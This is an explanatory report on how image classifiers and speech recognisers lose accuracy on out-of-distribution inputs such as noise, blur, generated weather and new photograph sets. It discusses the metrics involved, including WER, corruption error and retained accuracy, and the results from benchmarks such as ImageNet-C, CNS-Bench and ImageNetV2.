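# How image classifiers and speech recognisers perform on inputs unlike their training data

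## What counts as an out-of-distribution input, and how is the loss measured?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into written words. Developers now build both as neural networks. They collect many examples with known answers, called the training data, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as often as possible. In use, these programs receive inputs that differ from the training data, such as blurred or snowy photographs, calls from busy streets, and speech in accents rare in the training recordings. Accuracy usually falls on such inputs, by an amount that depends on the kind of change, its strength and what the training data contained.

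An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. It calculates a score for every label on its list and outputs the label with the highest score. A speech recogniser receives a recording as a series of sound-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 a second, which most systems first condense. Whisper, for example, computes the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and its network produces the text from those values (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*).

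### Why the usual test overstates performance

Developers measure how well a system works by running it on test data, examples they kept out of training. These examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, as they do in the field's two standard reference datasets.

For images, the reference dataset is the 1,000-class portion of ImageNet used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size since 2012 as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with a single correct label. The classes are often narrow, and 120 of them are breeds of dog. The organisers queried image search engines for each class name, in several languages, and paid people online to confirm that the object was there. They collected the validation and test images by the same procedure.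 Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose first-ranked label is correct, and random guessing would score 0.1%. The competition also used top-5 error, a more lenient score that counts an image as wrong only if the correct label is not among the five highest-ranked. The winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), against about 5% for a trained person.

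LibriSpeech has the same role for speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used benchmark in academic research. It contains roughly 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, which volunteers read aloud for the LibriVox project. Its test recordings are split into "test-clean" and "test-other", but these names are slightly misleading. *LibriTTS* (2019) explains that "clean" speakers were those whom an earlier recogniser transcribed with few errors, and that some of their recordings contain considerable background noise. LibriSpeech contains only read speech, and *SPGISpeech* (2021) points to a bias towards older works and older English because the books are out of copyright.

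Radford and colleagues report that the lowest published word error rate on LibriSpeech's test-clean set fell from 5.3% in 2015 to 1.4% in 2021, well below the 5.8% that the 2015 researchers had measured for people. They then tested wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech. Its error rate was 2.7% on test-clean but averaged 29.3% across thirteen other test sets, even though one of them was LibriSpeech's own test-other. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar gap for a different LibriSpeech-trained model, with error rates of 2.4% on test-clean and 34.3% on videos of paid participants in the United States chatting about everyday topics.

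A test set from the same source as the training data cannot show how a model performs on unlike inputs, because the model can score well by relying on any regularity the two sets share, including accidental ones. If nearly all the boats in a collection of photographs sit on blue water, a network can recognise boats by the water and still score well on held-back photographs from that collection. Radford and colleagues describe a case in which further training on ImageNet raised a classifier's accuracy there by 9.2% but did not improve its average accuracy on seven other sets of photographs of the same objects.

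### Changes that leave the right answer alone

The distribution of a dataset is, roughly, which kinds of input occur in it and how often. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training and test distributions. Test inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and those that differ from it in some systematic way are out-of-distribution. For example, a photograph of a bus in falling snow is out-of-distribution for a classifier whose training photographs of buses were all taken on clear days. A recording made in a pub is out-of-distribution for a speech recogniser trained in quiet rooms, even if the speaker reads the same kind of sentence. In both examples, the shift changes the input but not how to label or transcribe it correctly.

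In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) formally state the condition, which is known as covariate shift. The probability P(X) of meeting a given input X changes, while the probability P(Y|X) that Y is the correct label for that input stays the same.

The word "robustness" is often also used for two related problems, semantic shift and adversarial inputs. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the system never had. An ImageNet classifier cannot correctly label a picture of something outside its 1,000 classes, so it should flag the picture, and accuracy is the wrong measure. Adversarial inputs are ones that an attacker has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. Even slight alterations can greatly reduce accuracy. In Gupta and Passerone's small experiment,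 a classifier that labelled every picture correctly in a ten-class subset of ImageNet fell to 8.4% accuracy under one standard attack. Because attacks target a network's weak points, results on them are a poor guide to performance under ordinary degradation such as snow or traffic noise. Gupta and Passerone also put noisy and distorted inputs in a separate category, but this report counts them as distribution shift because the correct label stays the same.

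A photograph of a bus blurred into a grey smear is still labelled "bus" in the answer key, though nobody could identify it. Li and colleagues deliberately set the top strength of each of their distortions so high that either people or a standard classifier could only guess. At that strength, a wrong answer may be due to information lost from the picture, which better training could not recover.

### Counting wrong words and measuring noise

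A transcript can be partly right, so speech needs a finer measure than right or wrong. Word error rate (WER) compares the transcript with what the speaker said and counts the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a speaker says "Turn the lights off in the hall" and the recogniser returns "turn lights of in the hall please". It has deleted the first "the", substituted "of" for "off" and inserted "please". Three errors in seven spoken words give a rate of 3/7, or about 43%. All three errors count equally, although the missing "the" would hardly matter to a listener.

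Word accuracy is 1 − WER, here 57%. Because insertions count as errors but do not increase N, WER can exceed 100%, which makes word accuracy negative. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) reported a word accuracy of −2,061% for Whisper when it began repeating itself. One such recording can distort an average, and for their main comparison they counted every negative score as zero.

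WER also depends on how the text is standardised before errors are counted. Without this step, a program treats "twenty" and "20" as different words. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and format cut WER by as much as half on several datasets, usually because of quirks in the reference transcripts, and they warned that their own procedure might favour Whisper's style. De Oliveira and colleagues found that leaving punctuation in lowered word accuracy by about ten points for two recognisers that never output any. This matters for measuring shift because a new dataset tends to differ in its transcription conventions as well as its sounds. For instance, the transcribers of the casual videos wrote down every "um" and every repeated word. Audiobooks contain few of either, so part of that 34.3% may come from the convention rather than from the difficulty of the speech.

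The strength of background noise has its own scale. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, at 0 dB the two are equal, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) treats 10 dB as a reasonable threshold for recognisers and drops every recording below it. This keeps noise from distorting comparisons between groups of speakers, but it also means the results don't cover noisy rooms. Twenty people who transcribed sentences for de Oliveira and colleagues, with replays allowed, got 95.1% of the words right in clean recordings and 85.6% at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB.

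The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) doesn't describe the type of noise. A steady hiss and a room full of chatter can have the same SNR but reduce accuracy by different amounts. The ratio is also relative to each recording. Radford and colleagues set the level of added noise from the power of the individual example, so quieter speech received quieter noise.

### One loss, three numbers

Suppose that a recogniser's WER rises from 4% in a quiet room to 16% in a car. The absolute loss is 12 percentage points. The error ratio is 16/4, so the recogniser makes four times as many errors. Word accuracy has gone from 96% to 84%, and 84/96 is 87.5%, so the retained accuracy is 87.5%. All three statements are correct, and a reader who met only one of them could come away with a very different impression of the recogniser. The same arithmetic on the results above gives this:

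| Case | WER before and after | Points added | Error ratio | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4% → 16% | 12 | 4.0 | 87.5% |
| People, clean to noisy recordings (de Oliveira and colleagues) | 4.9% → 14.4% | 9.5 | 2.9 | 90.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, test-clean to other test sets (Radford and colleagues) | 2.7% → 29.3% | 26.6 | 10.9 | 72.7% |
| LibriSpeech-trained model, test-clean to casual talk (Liu and colleagues) | 2.4% → 34.3% | 31.9 | 14.3 | 67.3% |

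Measuring the loss in percentage points suits people who have to deal with the mistakes, since a 12-point rise in word error rate means 120 extra errors per thousand words spoken. The error ratio suits questions about workload, such as how much longer a person will spend correcting transcripts, but it makes systems that start with few errors look worse. A recogniser whose error rate rises from 2% to 8% has a ratio of 4, while one that goes from 10% to 25% has a ratio of only 2.5, despite making more errors in both conditions. Retained accuracy makes it easy to plot systems with different starting levels on one graph as a shift grows stronger, but it makes losses near the top of the scale look trivial. For example, a system that falls from 99% to 95% retains 96% of its accuracy even though its errors increase fivefold.

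For image classifiers, the loss is calculated the same way from top-1 accuracy. A classifier that drops from 80% to 60% loses 20 percentage points, doubles its error rate and keeps 75% of its original accuracy. The number of classes also matters, because random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet but 6.25% on a 16-class test such as LAION-C. A classifier with 7% accuracy is therefore well above chance on ImageNet but barely above it on LAION-C. Two other scores build on these measures. Corruption error divides a model's error on degraded images by that of a reference model, and effective robustness is the accuracy under a shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy would predict.

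Comparing error rates in percentage points or as ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues measured WER separately for women and men. Their LibriSpeech-trained model had a WER of 31.8% for women and 37.1% for men, a gap of 5.3 points. A model trained on 14,000 hours of social media video had WERs of 11.9% and 16.3%, a gap of 4.4 points. The second model's gap is smaller in points but larger relative to the women's rate, at 37% compared with 16%.

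Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, found the same thing with Dutch. They trained a recogniser on adult native speakers and tested it on read speech from five other groups, including children, older adults and non-native speakers. Training on artificially varied copies of the recordings lowered the average WER of those groups from 40.0% to 37.2%, and that of the adult native speakers from 9.5% to 6.9%. The average gap between the five groups and the adult native speakers therefore barely changed in percentage points, from 30.5 to 30.3, but it grew from 3.2 to 4.4 times the adult native speakers' own WER. WER fell for four of the five groups and rose from 57.2% to 57.5% for non-native adults, while the adult native speakers improved the most proportionally. The safest practice is to report each group's WER before and after, so that readers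 can calculate both the absolute and relative changes.

### Outside which distribution?

An input is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular system's training data. The same blurred photograph can be unlike one classifier's training data but typical of another's.

ImageNet-C is a widely used set of ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise, snow and similar defects. Its makers designed it for classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which largely lack such defects. Many later models were trained instead on pictures gathered in bulk from the web. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C defects and readily found similar pictures. They also computed a statistical distance between the collections, based on the features a network extracts from the pictures, where a smaller number means more alike. ImageNet-C was about 40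 from the web pictures, and their own set of deliberately bizarre distortions was about 70. Their third argument is that the new set must be less familiar to models because they do worse on it. This is weaker by itself, since a picture can be hard simply because little of the object remains visible. The search results are the most direct evidence, and they are enough to show that blur is not new to a model trained on such a collection.

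That check requires access to the training data, which nobody outside the company has for many current models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that many developers of large general-purpose models disclose their training collections only partly or not at all. They add that models are now trained in several stages on different data, so an input can be familiar from one stage and new to another. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both pictures and text, could use only models with public training data to verify that its pictures were unfamiliar. For other models, a test on blurred pictures still measures accuracy on blurred pictures, but a good score could reflect either an ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs or many blurred pictures in the training data.

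Even the reference datasets have leaked into training data to some extent. Some recent recognisers contain a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a public text collection for training such models, and found the source books of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test sentences. Only the text had leaked, so a recogniser would still have to transcribe the audio. To measure the effect, they trained language models with and without books of this kind and built recognisers on top. Including the books lowered WER from 3.94% to 3.50% on the test-clean sentences that had leaked and from 3.96% to 3.61% on those that had not, so memorised text is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

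## How fast does accuracy fall as a picture is degraded?

Accuracy usually falls little while the damage to a picture is slight, then falls faster as the damage grows. The starting point and steepness of the fall vary widely between kinds of damage and, to some extent, between classifiers. Measuring this requires testing classifiers on the same pictures damaged at several strengths. The best-known set of such pictures is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

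### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that damage a picture in 15 ways, called corruptions, and ran each at five severities on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This produced 75 damaged versions of each picture, or 3.75 million test images. Three corruptions add Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (which occurs because light arrives as separate photons) or impulse noise (coloured specks). Four blur the picture, imitating poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera or a camera moving quickly towards the object. The four weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, and the four digital ones are changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how classifiers cope with damage that is new to them.

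Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012:

Corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's top-1 error rates at the five severities of one corruption. A score of 100% means as many errors as AlexNet. A classifier can score well simply because it is accurate on clean pictures, so a second formula counts only the errors that the damage adds:

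Relative corruption error = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / (the same sum for AlexNet)

JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% on clean pictures to an average of 60.7%, a rise of 17.2 percentage points. ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean pictures. Its corruption error, which is its average error rate on compressed pictures divided by AlexNet's, was 77%, so its error rate on those pictures averaged about 0.77 × 60.7, or 46.7%. ResNet-50 therefore made almost a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed pictures, but its error rate rose by 22.8 points, about a third more than AlexNet's. The ratio of the two rises, 22.8 / 17.2, is ResNet-50's relative corruption error, about 133%. (The published figure is 132%; the difference is due to rounding.)

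The relative score is unstable for corruptions that lowered AlexNet's accuracy relatively little. JPEG compression lowered it by only 17.2 points, compared with 45.1 for Gaussian noise, so a few extra errors on compressed pictures change the ratio a lot. SqueezeNet, a small network, had a corruption error of 134% on JPEG but a relative corruption error of 229%.

### What the first results showed about newer networks

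Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 76.7% and a relative corruption error of 105.0%, compared with 100% for AlexNet on both measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on damaged pictures mainly because they did better on all pictures, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. Calculated from the published figures, AlexNet's average accuracy is about 21% on ImageNet-C, down from 56.5% on clean pictures, and ResNet-50's is about 39%, down from 76.1%. ResNet-50 lost slightly more percentage points, 37 against 35, but it kept about half of its accuracy, while AlexNet kept only 37% of its own. A larger network in the same paper, ResNeXt-101, did improve on AlexNet even in relative corruption error, at 80.1%.

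Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of damage. ResNet-50 averaged about 68% accuracy under changed brightness and 53% under JPEG compression, but less than 30% under frosted-glass blur and each of the three kinds of noise. These averages cover all five levels of severity, so they don't show at which level accuracy began to fall.

### Recent results at separate severities

Many later studies don't show how fast accuracy falls either, because they test only the top severity. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses severity 5 throughout and cites earlier work as the reason.

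Two 2026 papers report each severity separately, but they measure prediction sets instead of top-1 accuracy. A prediction set contains every label whose score passes a threshold, and coverage is the share of pictures whose set includes the correct label. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) sets its thresholds using clean pictures, and the sets for damaged pictures are often empty. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes at severity 5.

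| Corruption | Correct label listed, severity 3 | Correct label listed, severity 5 | Empty list, severity 5 | Only wrong labels, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84.1% | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Elastic stretching | 70.6% | 26.4% | 16.4% | 57.2% |
| Fog | 62.9% | 36.0% | 26.4% | 37.6% |
| Contrast | 60.0% | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.0% | 22.9% | 49.7% | 27.4% |

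Coverage fell by less than 10 points between severities 3 and 5 when brightness was changed, and by almost 55 when contrast was changed. At the top severity of contrast, usually no label scored high enough to make the list, whereas stretched pictures mostly produced lists of wrong labels. A user could notice an empty list and send the picture to a person, but a list of wrong labels would not alert them to the error. An empty list counts as a miss even if the top-ranked label was correct, so top-1 accuracy could be higher than these figures.

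*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tests three models that match pictures to written labels and were not trained on ImageNet's pictures. Each model gives a list of possible labels, and coverage is the share of pictures whose correct label is on the list. Averaged over Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur, coverage fell between severities 1 and 5 from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP, from 88.4% to 75.6% for OpenCLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP. These declines look small partly because the lists grew longer. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the lists averaged between 146 and 271 labels, which makes them of little use to anyone who needs one answer.

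*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP dropped visibly starting at severity 3 under Gaussian noise and severity 4 under shot noise. *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents a classifier of diseases in radish, potato and pointed gourd plants and tests it on five corruptions of its own. Accuracy was 99.57% on clean pictures, and added noise lowered it to 97.11% at severity 2, 67.33% at severity 3 and 20.16% at severity 5. Raising the brightness lowered accuracy sooner, to 90.21% at severity 1 and 23.85% at severity 5.

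Brightness was the mildest corruption for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C but the most damaging for the plant classifier. Leaf diseases often show as discolouration, which brightening can wash out, whereas the outline of an object such as a bus remains visible. The two datasets also define severity separately, so images at severity 5 may be far brighter in one than in the other.

### CNS-Bench: the same picture under a growing shift

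ImageNet-C simulates weather by adding effects to finished photographs. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to redraw the scene with gradually stronger changes in style or weather. Its 14 shifts are eight styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six kinds of heavy weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm).

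They took 100 ImageNet classes and trained a small add-on to the generator for each combination of class and shift, 1,400 in all. Each add-on is a set of changes to the generator's internal numbers, and a multiplier called the scale sets how much of the change to apply:

numbers used = original numbers + scale × add-on

At scale 0, the generator produces an ordinary picture of, for example, a school bus. Starting from the same random noise at scales 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 produces much the same bus in increasingly deep snow. The first quarter of the drawing steps settles the layout, so Dünkel and colleagues left the add-on off during those steps to preserve the object's shape and position.

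A strong add-on can erase the object. To measure how often this happened, people labelled pictures from the snow and cartoon shifts. Of the 2,966 pictures that had passed a check at scale 0, 2,110 still counted as showing the right object at scale 2.5. Counting the rest as classifier errors would have greatly exaggerated the fall in accuracy.

Dünkel and colleagues therefore built an automatic filter from four similarity checks. Two compare the picture with a written description of its class, and two compare it with its version at scale 0. The filter removes any picture that fails at least two of these checks. Measured against the human labels, it caught 88% of the pictures that had lost their object and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An earlier method, which used only the written description, caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it discarded were disproportionately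 the hard ones, so it made classifiers look more robust than they were. The final set has 192,168 pictures. People checked 300 of them and found three that no longer showed the right object.

The test covered more than 40 classifiers, each choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The table gives top-1 accuracy for six of them, averaged over the 14 shifts. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. ViT and DeiT3 are transformers, which split a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. DeiT3 uses a more modern training recipe than ViT. VMamba processes the patches in sequence, and this version of CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the web.

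| Classifier | Scale 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt (base) | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| ViT (base) | 87% | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 69% |
| DeiT3 (base) | 91% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| VMamba (base) | 91% | 91% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| CLIP (large) | 87% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

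All six models lost at most two points of accuracy up to scale 1. ResNet-50 then lost four, five and eight points over the next three steps. These figures are averages over very different shifts. In the plots in the supplement to *CNS-Bench*, the largest losses at scale 2.5 were roughly 40 points for cartoon style and 30 for pencil sketch, but only about 10 for snow.

Dünkel and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs from OOD-CV, a dataset with only ten object categories, and tested it on generated snow, rain and fog. Its accuracy stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at scale 2.0. Fog lowered accuracy the most, perhaps because thick fog can hide most of an object.

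### The order of classifiers changes with severity

At scale 1, CLIP trailed ResNet-50 by two points. It was one point ahead at scale 1.5 and ten points ahead at scale 2.5, so the better choice could depend on whether the model will be used in clear conditions or in heavy snow or dust. Dünkel and colleagues found a similar reversal in accuracy drops under the painting style, where ViT lost the least at a low scale but more than others at high scales. In the cartoon style, the order stayed the same. The order also changed when they tested seven severities of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the reversals don't come only from generated pictures.

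The two summary scores can rank models differently for the same reason. Over the 14 shifts, ConvNeXt had a lower corruption error than DeiT3 (35.9% against 39.6%) but a higher relative corruption error (68.6% against 61.0%). ConvNeXt's accuracy started two points higher and ended level with DeiT3's, so it lost more accuracy despite being more accurate overall.

### Failure points

With a graded series of each picture, a tester can record the severity at which the classifier first goes wrong. Dünkel and colleagues call this the picture's failure point:

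failure point = the smallest scale at which the predicted label differs from the correct one

The shape of the accuracy curve depends largely on how many pictures start to fail at each severity. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures correctly and 50 of them fail over five severities. If ten fail at each step, accuracy falls evenly from 90% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5. If two, three, forty, three and two fail, accuracy is 98%, 95%, 55%, 52% and 50%. Accuracy averages 70% in both cases, so the corruption error would be the same, but in the second case the classifier is nearly perfect up to severity 2 and poor from severity 3.

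This example assumes that a misclassified picture stays misclassified as severity increases, but some pictures may be classified correctly again. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich changed the size of pictures slightly from frame to frame, and ResNet-18's top label changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Accuracy at a given severity can therefore be higher than the share of pictures that have not yet been misclassified, but never lower.

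In CNS-Bench, failures increased gradually for snow, which mostly covers parts of the object. For cartoon style, they clustered around scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may switch to predicting "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If so, many of these errors occur partly because each picture is allowed only one label, since a cartoon of a fox is also, in a sense, a page from a comic book. Classifiers also differed under the painting style, where DeiT3's failures increased gradually with scale while ConvNeXt's rose sharply at 1.5.

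### Plateau, decline and floor

As a picture is degraded, accuracy can go through three stages. At first it hardly changes, because the damage alters the scores the network gives to labels but seldom alters which label scores highest. Accuracy starts to decline once wrong labels outscore the correct one in many pictures. In the last stage, the network's answers no longer depend on the object, and accuracy is at chance (0.1% on ImageNet).

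As noise increases, accuracy tends to hold steady and then fall steeply, as it did for the plant classifier and the CLIP-based one. With generated weather, accuracy also holds steady at first, but then falls more gently. The effect of brightness varies. Accuracy declined gradually on ImageNet-C, while for the diseased leaves it began to fall at once. Cartoon style can cause a sudden drop at one scale. Judging by coverage, contrast changes bring performance closest to chance, although no accuracy figure here falls that low. ResNet-50 averaged about 23% under impulse noise, its worst corruption, which is still more than 200 times chance.

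The length of a plateau also depends on how a benchmark's makers spaced its severity levels. People could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of CNS-Bench pictures at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Much of the flat stretch up to scale 1 may therefore be due to how little the pictures had visibly changed, rather than to classifiers withstanding a real disturbance. The rise in visibility around 1.5 may also contribute to the cluster of cartoon failures there.

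Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, pointed out that the effect of ImageNet-C's preset severity settings depends on the picture. The same increase in brightness can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read. They replaced the settings with an estimate of how much visual information each damaged picture had lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On this measure, ImageNet-C's five severities left much of the range untested, so a curve drawn through them can miss the point where a classifier starts to fail.

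### Is the object still recognisable at the highest severity?

Zaigrajew and colleagues left severity 5 out of their experiments because the damage often hides the object, a problem that also arises at LAION-C's highest strengths. This matters most for studies that report only severity 5, because readers cannot tell from their results whether a model failed because the image had lost too much information or because the model made poor use of what remained.

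Results at severity 5 can still be meaningful. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, SigLIP's lists contained the correct label for 53% of pictures. Randomly chosen lists of the same average length, at most 271 of the 1,000 labels, would contain it about 27% of the time, so the pictures still held usable information about the object. Comparisons between classifiers also remain fair, because all of them receive the same pictures. Severity 5 results alone can't show how much of the lost accuracy better training could recover. That requires a human score on the same pictures, which Shen and colleagues collected from 7,718 people.

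### Do generated pictures add a shift of their own?

Classifiers can also make errors because of quirks in how the generator draws. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labelled only 68% of ordinary pictures that the generator drew from plain text prompts. Dünkel and colleagues raised this to 74% by adjusting the generator's internal description of each class to match ImageNet's photographs. After filtering, accuracy was 91% at scale 0, above the roughly 80% that ResNet-50 scores on real ImageNet pictures. The filtered set is evidently easy, so absolute accuracy on it is a poor guide to accuracy on real photographs.

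The drop in accuracy from scale 0 is more trustworthy, because every series starts from a generated picture and any constant effect of the generator cancels out. Effects that grow with the scale remain. For example, an add-on for snow may also bring in whatever else tends to appear in snowy pictures, and Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended shift.

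A check against real weather is inconclusive. On OOD-CV's 500 photographs taken in bad weather, accuracy was 68.4%, well below the results on generated weather. Accuracy was again lowest in fog, at 62.5%, but that figure is based on only 24 photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the larger loss to other differences in the real photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. That is plausible, but real bad weather often comes with those problems, so a user would face them together.

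Two of the filter's four checks rely on CLIP's score for how well a picture matches a description, which may favour CLIP in the table above. Dünkel and colleagues also kept a series only if it passed at every scale, and fewer than half of the 420,000 generated pictures remained. The discarded series are probably the ones the shift altered most, so the published curves may understate how fast accuracy falls.

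## How much accuracy is lost on new photographs of the same objects?

A classifier can also lose accuracy on clear, undamaged pictures if they come from a different source than its training pictures. Models built up to 2018 lost an average of about 12 percentage points on new pictures collected by repeating ImageNet's own procedure, and an average of 40 or more on photographs of household objects taken at odd angles. This kind of shift has no severity scale, and it is often hard to say exactly what has changed.

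### ImageNetV2: the same procedure, repeated

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had also searched, and used only those uploaded around the same time as the originals, because objects such as phones have changed since. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates for a class and asked them to select every picture that showed the object. As in the original task, they told workers to ignore clutter and avoid drawings and paintings.

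At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A low value usually indicates a confusing photograph or a doubtful label. Recht and colleagues also put some of the original validation images in the grids, so the same workers judged old and new pictures. For each class, they sampled ten new photographs whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the originals. The resulting 10,000 pictures, known as ImageNetV2, had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals.

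Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet, the most accurate, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% of the best model in the 2013 competition, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress. These losses are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is at most one point.

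### Had researchers overfitted to the old test set?

For years, researchers had tested models on the same validation images and kept the designs that scored best. Some of those designs may have suited these particular pictures by luck, which would inflate their scores. Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

loss = effect of reusing the old pictures + effect of differences between the collections + chance

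To separate the first two, they compared older and newer models. Newer models come out of more rounds of selection on the old pictures, so overfitting should make their gains shrink on new ones. Instead, the gains grew slightly:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scores one percentage point higher on the old test set scores 1.11 points higher on the new one. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy, although they could not rule out a form of overfitting that inflates every model's score equally.

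The researchers suspected the new pictures were a little harder to classify. To test how much the choice of pictures matters, they drew two more sets from the same candidates, this time favouring photographs that more workers had selected.

| Pictures chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
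| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, but average accuracy differs between them by about 14 points. The worst and best convolutional networks published after AlexNet differ in accuracy by roughly the same amount.

### A bias in the matching

These results are puzzling because ImageNetV2's selection frequencies matched those of the old set, so its pictures should not have been harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the match was misleading, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is.

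They compare the problem to sorting coins. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that happen to land heads each time. On paper these match the trick coins perfectly, but in the next ten flips they will average five heads. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a filter for recognisability, while the Flickr candidates had not. If eight out of ten workers select a Flickr candidate, its score is therefore more likely to be a lucky overestimate than the same score for an ImageNet picture. In terms of probability:

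P(true frequency | measured frequency) ∝ P(measured frequency | true frequency) × P(true frequency)

The first factor on the right is the same for both collections, but the last one differs because highly recognisable pictures are rarer among the unfiltered candidates. In a simplified, illustrative model from Engstrom and colleagues, matching with n workers per picture produces a new set in which a share n/(n + 4) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles unfiltered Flickr. With ten workers, 4/14 of the set, or 29%, is in effect unfiltered.

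Forty workers then judged each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were in fact less recognisable. Repeating the matching on the original data with five workers per picture instead of ten increased the loss of accuracy from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy measurements cause the loss.

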